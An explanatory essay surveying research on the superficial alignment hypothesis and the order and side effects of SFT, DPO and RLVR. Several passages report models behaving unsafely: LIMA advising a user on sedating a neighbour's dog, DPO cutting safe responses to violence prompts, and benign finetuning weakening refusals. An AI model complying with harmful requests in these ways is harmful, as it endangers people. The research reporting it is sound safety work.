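Some of the evidence suggests that finetuning mostly brings out abilities a base model already has. Hewitt and colleagues' models answered requests after training on answers alone, and three handwritten rules produced some of the same behavior without any training. But Olmo 3 solved far more competition problems after DPO and RLVR than after SFT, and that gain is hard to describe as a change of format.

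The claim that finetuning adds little is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" has a broad sense here and covers both instruction finetuning and preference training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the hypothesis, and their argument has three steps:

1. Pretraining gives a model almost all its knowledge and skill.
2. Later training teaches it which format and style to use with users.
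3. A small number of examples is therefore enough for later training.

The hypothesis has a weak version, that later training takes little data and compute relative to the abilities it brings out, and a strong version, that later training adds no abilities at all. Evidence for the weak version doesn't establish the strong one, because a small amount of training can still teach something new, just as a chess player can learn to castle from two sentences.

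### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by finetuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used ordinary SFT and no preference training. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model finetuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

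Training a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't raise ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a few examples of a kind the training data lacked also helped a lot. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, failures in live dialogue fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

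These results support the third step of the argument, at least for everyday requests, but are weaker evidence for the first. "Equal or better" counts ties as successes, and raters still preferred GPT-4's answers 57 per cent of the time. The comparison also measured what raters liked, and Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers could overlook factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. LIMA also responded unsafely to 4 of 10 malicious prompts, and told one user which sedative to put in a neighbour's dog's food.

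### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how finetuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had a finetuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the finetuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens that changed most were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly stayed the same, and the two models differed less as the answer went on.

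If finetuning mainly changes style, a prompt might be able to replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example exchanges. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Base model with a plain template | Base model with URIAL | Finetuned version |
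|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt worked better than the developers' own finetuning. But the prompt's three examples imitated ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a summary, so the method relied partly on the results of OpenAI's preference training. Lin and colleagues also warn that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require finetuning.

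The token counts are harder to interpret than the prompting results. Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so changing a few tokens can change the whole answer. In Lin and colleagues' test, the base model predicted each token from the text the finetuned model had already written, so it didn't have to make any of the earlier choices itself.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the base model Qwen3 4B with RLVR, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent by itself,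 and the later substitutions added the other 5.2 points. In one example, these substitutions led the base model to check whether two sets of solutions overlapped, which it had failed to do alone. So finetuning can change a small share of a model's tokens and still greatly change what the model can do.

### Style levels off before accuracy

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the third step on tasks with right and wrong answers. They finetuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

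They also trained Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA data or 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5 per cent. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24 per cent. A judge's preferences, which are the main evidence in the LIMA paper, can therefore favour the model that solves fewer problems.

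Extra examples might only teach a model to use its existing skills more reliably, so continued gains don't by themselves refute the first step. In another test, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote two-step questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining, and put a description of the event in the prompt. The base model answered 34 per cent correctly. Finetuning on LIMA, which teaches a model to answer in a chat format, raised this to 48 per cent, and finetuning on other two-step questions raised it to 71 per cent. Format accounts for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

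### Measuring superficiality in bits

Critics and defenders of the hypothesis often disagree because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a developer can achieve by retraining only the model's output layer. It finds that much of alignment is superficial by this measure, but that reasoning and the use of context require deeper changes.

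Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a more general definition. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target using the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

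The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a LoRA adapter, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared by program length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program when one is available.

Some targets needed only a very short program, such as the one of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) that brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. Higher scores could require far longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 58.4 per cent from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and its performance levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. The finished version of SmolLM3 reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly improved it. LIMA's success with little data and Raghavendra and colleagues' gains from more data can therefore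 be points on the same curve of score against program length.

These lengths are upper limits, since no general procedure can find the shortest program. SmolLM3's later training also included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of its improvement.

The definition suits the weak version better than the strong one because it measures information but not computation. A short program can acquire a great deal of skill at chess by playing against itself. Similarly, a short program could supply problems and a checker and run RLVR for weeks, and its length wouldn't show whether the model had gained a new ability.

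### One attempt or many

RLVR is a useful test of the strong version because the model learns only from its own answers. Researchers usually compare two measures. Pass@1 is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 5 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and RLVR raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only the first, so average pass@256 falls from 99.7 to 50 per cent.

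Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before RLVR than after it when given 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

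Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested these reversals and found that many lacked statistical support. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine public models showed a clear reversal, and that result wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests. The limits also distort the comparison, because the starting models reach them more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model, but two with 7 billion didn't.

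The losses came from 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, one starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Hard problems still became easier on average.

A reversal therefore shows that training lost some solutions, but not whether it gained others. Reversals also don't always occur. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through RLVR on GSM8K and found that pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They still favour Yue and colleagues' interpretation, partly because the model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes did not become clearer.

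If RLVR only makes likely solutions more likely, a developer should be able to get the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes one method, which samples whole answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. For example, a power of 4 would change the probabilities of two answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.835 and 0.165. The method matched reinforcement learning on some single-attempt tests. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Qwen3 4B, it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while RLVR reached 84.4. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems, though the length limit the researchers set may have reduced its accuracy.

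### Combining skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from artificial tasks, in which researchers control what the model has already learned. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model the functions $f$ and $g$ separately and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a game in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. After reinforcement learning, the model could build expressions with structures absent from its training.

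What a model learned beforehand affects whether reinforcement learning gives it new solutions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), when models had learned only the component skills, reinforcement learning led to solutions that the original model didn't match even with many attempts. When SFT had already covered the combined task, the SFT model matched the reinforcement-trained model within 32 attempts.

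Having the components isn't always enough, because a model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only 0.08 per cent of the time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an example with problems that chain four operations on a string of text. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. Supervised training on combinations brought it to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

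Qu uses such results to reconcile the two sides. If a model can already produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes it produce them more often. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If the components are missing, the model first needs other training.

Some tests have found limits to what reinforcement learning can teach. In *OMEGA* (2025), it improved familiar mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-weight model learned to combine skills in programs that simulate bouncing objects, but failed on qualitatively new motion. Results from one small model and one set of mathematics problems can't establish a limit for much larger systems.

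The difference between a more frequent solution and a new one is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 90 per cent of the time. It completes 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, so the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable in a test with 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 99 per cent, the model solves the long problem 37 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but for any practical purpose the solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving the steps that make up longer solutions.

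### Which version holds at each stage

For domain-specific finetuning, the strong version is false whenever pretraining missed something the field requires. Continued pretraining can supply new facts, though it may take many rewritten copies of each document. One could count continued pretraining as pretraining, but then the hypothesis would cover only the SFT part of this stage. In that part, the weak version holds for formats and familiar tasks but fails for facts the model has never seen.

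Instruction finetuning fits the hypothesis best. For ordinary chat, even the strong version is nearly right, since a base model can already match requests with answers and a prompt can bring out much of the same behaviour. The strong version fails when the training data contain skills that the model lacks. Yang's controlled experiments support this. A small Qwen model trained with SFT stayed ahead of its base model through 4,096 attempts, while four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200. The weak version holds even when SFT teaches new skills, because SFT uses a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

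Preference training on judgements of chat answers mostly changes how often a model gives answers it could already write, so the weak version is true and the strong version is nearly true. Olmo 3's DPO gains in mathematics and code are too large to come from changes in tone, but the published scores don't show whether the model learned new solutions or became more likely to produce ones it could already reach. For RLVR, the experiments on combined skills contradict the strong version. The weak version holds where a model can already produce usable solutions, but is doubtful where the model needs supervised training before reinforcement learning can begin.

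## The order of the stages

Developers who use all three stages usually train the model first on text from the field, then on instructions, and finally on preferences. Leaving out a stage, as the Olmo 3 team did, shows what that stage adds, but not whether it has to come at that point in the order.

### Why the order should matter

Each stage starts from the previous stage's probabilities. With enough data and training, SFT moves those probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data, wherever they started. Preference training with a KL penalty instead multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward.

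Suppose 30 per cent of the answers in an SFT dataset are short and the rest are long, and short answers earn 1 point more reward. If SFT comes first, preference training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of short answers from 30 to 76 per cent. If SFT comes last, it returns the share to 30 per cent, erasing the effect of the preference training. Two preference stages should give the same result in either order, because each multiplies an answer's probability by a factor, and the order of multiplication does not matter. In practice, training stops early and covers few of the possible prompts, so some of what an earlier stage taught normally survives.

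*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers from outside the model can show it behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably, while training on its own answers corrects the mistakes it makes. This is a good reason to put SFT before reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model already writes. It doesn't settle, however, when to train on the domain material.

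### Starting from a base model or an instruct model

*StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) compared three pipelines for building a statistics model from the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. Pipelines 1 and 2 began with the base model and continued its pretraining on 7,496 excerpts from papers and 1,203 definitions of statistical terms. Both then used SFT on statistics and mathematics, followed by DPO. Pipeline 2 added general instruction finetuning before the statistics SFT. Pipeline 3 began with Meta's instruct model and used SFT and DPO without continued pretraining.

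The tests were GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 287 five-option questions from practice exams in introductory statistics, and ARC, a set of school science questions. For pipeline 3, the table follows the SFT version that led to the final model:

| Model | GSM8K | Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.9 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| Pipeline 1 after SFT | 33.9 | 26.1 | 43.5 |
| Pipeline 1 after DPO | 27.9 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
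| Pipeline 2 after SFT | 36.5 | 25.8 | 43.5 |
| Pipeline 2 after DPO | 27.0 | 26.1 | 43.2 |
| Meta's instruct model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| Pipeline 3 after SFT | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Pipeline 3 after DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

The models built from the base model answered 74 to 76 of the statistics questions correctly at every stage. Pipeline 3 started with 108 correct answers and ended with 119. Zeng and Huang conclude that a model must be good at following instructions before it can make use of domain training.

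A simpler explanation is that the experiment mostly compares a small instruction stage with a large one. Their instruction finetuning was one pass through 115,000 examples, and it lowered the GSM8K score from 29.5 to 26.7. Meta's instruct model scored 64.4 before they trained it further. They describe Meta's finetuning as large-scale without giving a figure, but it was almost certainly far larger than theirs. Pipeline 3 also skipped continued pretraining, so the starting model isn't the only difference. A proper test of order would use the same texts and instructions in both orders. Doll and colleagues' German medical models, which had continued pretraining after instruction finetuning, show that the reverse order can at least work if the developer merges the weights afterwards.

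The multiple-choice format could also explain why the statistics score didn't change. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on survey opinions, three base models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9 per cent of questions before any finetuning. If Zeng and Huang's base model also kept choosing one letter, its score would stay close to that letter's share of the right answers, however much statistics it had learned.

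Pipeline 3 improved by only 11 questions out of 287, or 3.8 percentage points, and the standard error of a score on that many questions is about 2.9 points. The gap of more than 40 questions between the finished models is much too large to be due to chance.

The effect of DPO is better evidence that the starting point matters. DPO on about 4,800 pairs lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points in pipeline 1 and 9.5 in pipeline 2, but raised it by 4.4 in pipeline 3. Zeng and Huang suggest that the weaker models couldn't pick up the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

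However, domain SFT can harm an instruct model. Even one pass through GSM8K's training problems lowered its GSM8K test score from 64.4 to 55.1, perhaps because Meta's training had already taught it better ways to solve such problems. Zeng and Huang also tried a last round of domain SFT after DPO. A full pass lowered all three scores, while a 150-step run did little harm but didn't raise the statistics score.

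A developer with a small budget should still start from a good instruct model, because the instruction finetuning that someone else has paid for is hard to reproduce.

### When the preferences come from another field

A hospital may have plenty of clinical text but no judgements of which clinical answers are better. It could use preference data from another field and adapt the model to its own field with SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested such combinations on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B.

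In their main test, the human preferences concerned summaries of Reddit posts, and the aim was to summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than the dataset's original one. These are the results for Llama with DPO:

| SFT data | Preference data | Win rate on Reddit (%) | Win rate on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reddit | 85.2 | 38.3 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
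| News | Reddit | 67.8 | 56.8 |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | 91.9 | 65.6 |
| Reddit and news mixed | Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| News, written by a larger model | News, written by a larger model | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Among the runs that used human preferences, mixed SFT transferred best to news. SFT on news alone was no better for news than SFT on Reddit, and much worse for Reddit. Adding a round of Reddit SFT before DPO made up most of this shortfall. DPO apparently works best when the model has already been trained on both the target task and the kind of answer in the preference pairs.

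The order of two SFT stages also mattered. Without any preference training, the model trained on news and then Reddit won 56.4 per cent of its news comparisons, while the model trained on Reddit and then news won only 35.2 per cent. A model trained on news alone won 54.9 per cent, so the last SFT stage does not simply determine the result. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news damaged the model's ability to summarise. But news training did no such damage when it started from the base model, so it is hard to draw a general rule from the result. Mixing the news and Reddit data avoids the problem.

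The method in the last row of the table uses no human preferences. A larger model wrote a new summary of each article, which served as the SFT answer and as the preferred answer in each DPO pair. The original summary was the rejected answer. The test favours this method because the judge compares the model's output with the same kind of summary used as rejected answers in training. The larger model's skill doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the trained model won only 62.9 per cent of its comparisons on news when the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead. A tenth of the generated news data worked almost as well as all of it. SFT alone on the generated summaries reached 83.4 per cent, more than SFT and DPO together.

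The gains came with a loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries of the same text and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.31 after mixed SFT and 0.24 after SFT and DPO on Reddit. With the generated news data, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO and similar methods that train on fixed examples. About 10 per cent of the summaries followed one template, which opens with "The article discusses" and moves on to what the author argues and recommends. The larger model used the template about as often, but only about 0.2 per cent of human summaries followed it. GRPO on the same data kept more variety, at 0.25, and still won 80.2 per cent of its news comparisons.

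With Reddit data in both stages, DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, with win rates of 58.1 and 58.8 per cent. On Reddit, DPO won 89.9 per cent and GRPO 62.6. Karouzos and colleagues also describe DPO as brittle when the field changes, because its scores fall so far between Reddit and news. But its drop was larger than GRPO's because it did much better on Reddit, which is no reason to avoid it.

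The choice of data matters more for some tasks than for others. When the preferences came from an engineering forum and the questions from a cooking forum, most combinations that didn't use generated answers scored within a few points of one another. The differences were somewhat larger when a judge was told to penalise engineering-style answers to cooking questions.

In one test, a later stage made the model much less safe. After SFT on a larger model's answers, Olmo 3 gave safe responses to 95.6 per cent of prompts about violence. DPO on pairs in which those same answers were preferred lowered this to 63.1 per cent. Three of the four other preference methods, including GRPO, left the rate above 95 per cent. The DPO loss may be the cause, since it allows both answers in a pair to become less probable.

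### Removing a leaning that an earlier stage taught

Training on survey opinions makes it easier to see what remains from earlier training after a later stage, because the researcher can set the exact proportion of each opinion in the data. Liu and colleagues used eleven mixtures, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent Democratic answers in steps of 10 percentage points. All other examples gave the majority Republican answer. They measured a model's leaning as the share of Democratic answers among its answers that matched either party's majority.

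One study used SFT to give versions of Llama 3.1 8B eleven different political leanings, from 0 to 99 per cent Democratic, then tried to bring each version back to 50 per cent with a second round of training. A second round of SFT succeeded every time, using training data that was between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to their original leanings, and a model with an extreme leaning needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

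The mathematics of the two losses predicts this. Let $p$ be the share of pairs that prefer the Democratic answer $D$ to the Republican answer $R$. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi(R)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With balanced data, $p/(1-p)$ is 1, so DPO leaves the model's original leaning unchanged. SFT on balanced data instead has its lowest loss when both answers are equally likely, wherever the model started. The formula also explains why DPO exaggerates the majority. Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, so with 60 per cent Democratic pairs the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A neutral model would then give the Democratic answer 98 per cent of the time, and one that started at 1 per cent would reach 37 per cent.

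SFT may have erased more than DPO and GRPO partly because its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 40 times as high.

GRPO had no KL penalty in this experiment, but it can still preserve an extreme leaning. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of its groups of eight samples won't contain that answer, and a group of identical answers provides no training signal.

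Swapping DPO and GRPO also changed the outcome. In a comparison where training was balanced in every stage except the last, Llama's leaning on party questions exceeded the mixture in the data by an average of 0.2 percentage points with DPO before GRPO, and by 17.3 points with GRPO before DPO. Across three base models, each tested on party, education and religion, the exaggeration was smaller with GRPO last in eight of the nine cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its samples hardly vary, which leaves GRPO with a weak signal. Some differences are unreliable. For OLMo 2 on party questions, the figures were 4.0 and 8.1 points, but repeat runs with other random seeds had standard deviations of 3.4 and 8.7 points.

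Neither order was reliably better at removing a leaning. The table gives the number of starting models, out of eleven, that no mixture in the last stage could bring back to balance:

| Base model | DPO, then GRPO | GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8 | 0 |

When only DPO or only GRPO followed SFT, at most two of the eleven failed. This doesn't prove that combining the two methods makes a leaning harder to remove, because the longer paths also included two stages of training toward the leaning. SFT and the middle stage both used the original mixture, and only the last stage was meant to correct the leaning.

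### Similar answers, different histories

Two models that give the same answers on a test can still respond differently to later attempts to change those answers. Liu and colleagues took 297 versions of Llama whose first SFT stage had made them Republican, neutral or Democratic, and tried to push each one towards the other party's answers. They counted how often an answer switched from the model's own side to the other side's.

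Among models that ended up Democratic after two stages, those with a neutral first stage were the easiest to sway with a prompt. An instruction to ignore the question and give the Republican answer switched 39 per cent of their answers. It switched 14 per cent for models that had been Democratic from the start and 2 per cent for those that had begun as Republican.

Changing the weights produced a different ranking. When the researchers halved the last stage's update, 59 per cent of answers switched in the models that had begun as Republican, 13 per cent in those that had begun as neutral and 1 per cent in those that had always been Democratic. This is not very surprising, since undoing part of an update brings back some of what came before. Further finetuning is a fairer test. Finetuning on forty examples with Republican answers, on questions outside the test, switched 83 per cent of answers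 in three-stage models that had begun as Republican and 28 per cent in those that had begun as Democratic. The gap was smaller for two-stage models, at 37 per cent against 26 per cent.

The prompt results varied more between base models than the finetuning results did, and all of these tests used questions about party. Even so, the results give developers who build on someone else's model a reason to ask how it was trained. If the last stage reversed an earlier tendency, a little more finetuning may bring that tendency back, and testing the finished model's answers won't reveal this risk.

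### General instructions before domain tasks

Working pipelines often include domain material both before and after instruction finetuning. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* describes one from China Telecom. The team continued pretraining Qwen3 14B on about 800 billion tokens, with more science, code and synthetic reasoning data towards the end. It then finetuned the model on about 4 million instructions, first on general requests and conversations, then on science, programming and tasks with specific constraints.

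The reasoning resembles that behind a school curriculum, in which pupils learn to follow instructions before they specialise. To stop the second phase from erasing what the model learned in the first, the Ruyi2 team kept a fixed proportion of general instructions in the domain data. For the same reason, a smaller model in the same family had 10 per cent general text in its continued pretraining. The sequence is less strict than its description suggests, because the later phase is a mixture that leans towards the domain. That fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that mixed SFT transferred better than SFT on one field at a time. But the team reports no test of another order, and its good scores against the original Qwen3 models could come from the extra data rather than the order.

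### Combining SFT and preference training

A developer can also avoid choosing an order by training on good answers and preferences at the same time. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does this with a single loss:

$$L = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{o(y_w \mid x)}{o(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad o = \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer $y_w$. The second is small when the odds $o$ of the preferred answer are much higher than those of the rejected answer $y_l$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.111, a ratio of 2.25, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $1.609 + 0.368 = 1.977$. Halving both probabilities would leave the second term almost unchanged but raise the first to 2.303, so ORPO penalises a fall in both probabilities,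 which DPO allows.

ORPO has no reference model, which saves memory, but it also has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Every example also needs a rejected answer, so a developer has to generate worse answers for an ordinary instruction dataset before using it.

Combining the losses doesn't remove the need for the right data. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on Llama, ORPO trained only on Reddit data won fewer than half of its comparisons on news, with or without a separate round of SFT on Reddit first. After SFT on mixed Reddit and news text, it won 57.0 per cent, so it gained from the separate stage it was meant to make unnecessary. It still did worse than DPO, which won 68.5 per cent after the same mixed SFT. ORPO did better in the safety test, where it was one of the three methods that preserved the safe answers Olmo 3 had learned from SFT. The SFT term in its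 loss probably helped, because it kept training the model on those answers.

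## What later finetuning erases, and how to limit it

Liu and colleagues wanted their last stage to erase a leaning that an earlier stage had taught. Most developers instead want a new stage to add something without changing the rest of the model's behavior, but this seldom happens. Domain finetuning can lower a model's general ability. Preference training can lower its scores on older benchmarks, a loss known as the alignment tax. Almost any later finetuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. These losses have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for another.

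### Why learning one thing can damage another

The finetuning loss measures only the new examples, but finetuning changes weights that also produce the model's old behaviour. For example, suppose a toy model has three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which all start at 1. Its answer to an old question is $a+b$, and its answer to a new question is $a+c$. The correct answers are 2 and 3 respectively, so the model gets the old question right and the new one wrong. Gradient descent on the squared error of the new answer raises $a$ and $c$ equally until both are 1.5. The new answer is then correct, but the old one has risen from 2 to 2.5.

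The damage was avoidable, since $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=2$ would answer both questions correctly. The loss had no term for the old question, so it did not favour that solution. If the developer trains on both questions together, gradient descent ends at about $a=1.33$, $b=0.67$ and $c=1.67$, which also answers both correctly.

Many of a language model's billions of weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. A model can therefore forget without running out of capacity, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places showed.

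### General ability and the alignment tax

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much general ability a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, loses in domain SFT. Training on questions about financial reports raised its accuracy on them from 34.2 to 61.5 per cent, but its average on three general multiple-choice tests fell from 57.8 to 50.4. Guessing would score about 25 on those tests, so the model lost more than a fifth of its margin over guessing. Medical SFT lowered the average by 6.4 points and legal SFT by 5.8.

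OpenAI found a similar loss when it trained InstructGPT with PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and on translating French into English. The size of this alignment tax matters for safety because, as OpenAI pointed out, people are less likely to adopt an alignment method that makes models worse at tasks they care about.

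OpenAI tried two repairs. The first, a larger KL penalty, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. The penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it protects scores on reading tests at best indirectly. It also limits the changes that OpenAI wanted.

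In the second repair, which worked better, OpenAI trained the model on some of GPT-3's pretraining text between PPO updates, using the ordinary next-token loss. This reduced the score drops on all the affected tests without lowering contractors' preference for the model's answers. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind it on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

Preference training doesn't have to cause such losses. DPO raised Olmo 3's scores in mathematics and programming, probably because its preference pairs included those subjects. By contrast, OpenAI's prompts were mostly requests to write or brainstorm something, and less than a fifth involved classification or answering questions.

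### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that finetuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca made them more likely to help with harmful requests, even though nothing in the data was meant to have that effect.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 finetuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples from one of five datasets. They measured how many of 288 harmful requests each model complied with, and counted a rise of at least 10 percentage points in the compliance rate as a weakened refusal.

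The type of data strongly affected how much finetuning weakened refusals. In the seven main models, LoRA finetuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on the instruction dataset Dolly in 18, and on a set of coding requests in 15. The median rises in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. Finetuning on school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K.

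However, developers can't assume that mathematics data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama 3.1 8B kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' test. The training settings presumably matter as well as the data. Chance also matters, since Cao and colleagues' repeat runs with the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

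Cao and colleagues tested whether "forgetting" meant that the finetuned models could no longer recognise harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the finetuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests.

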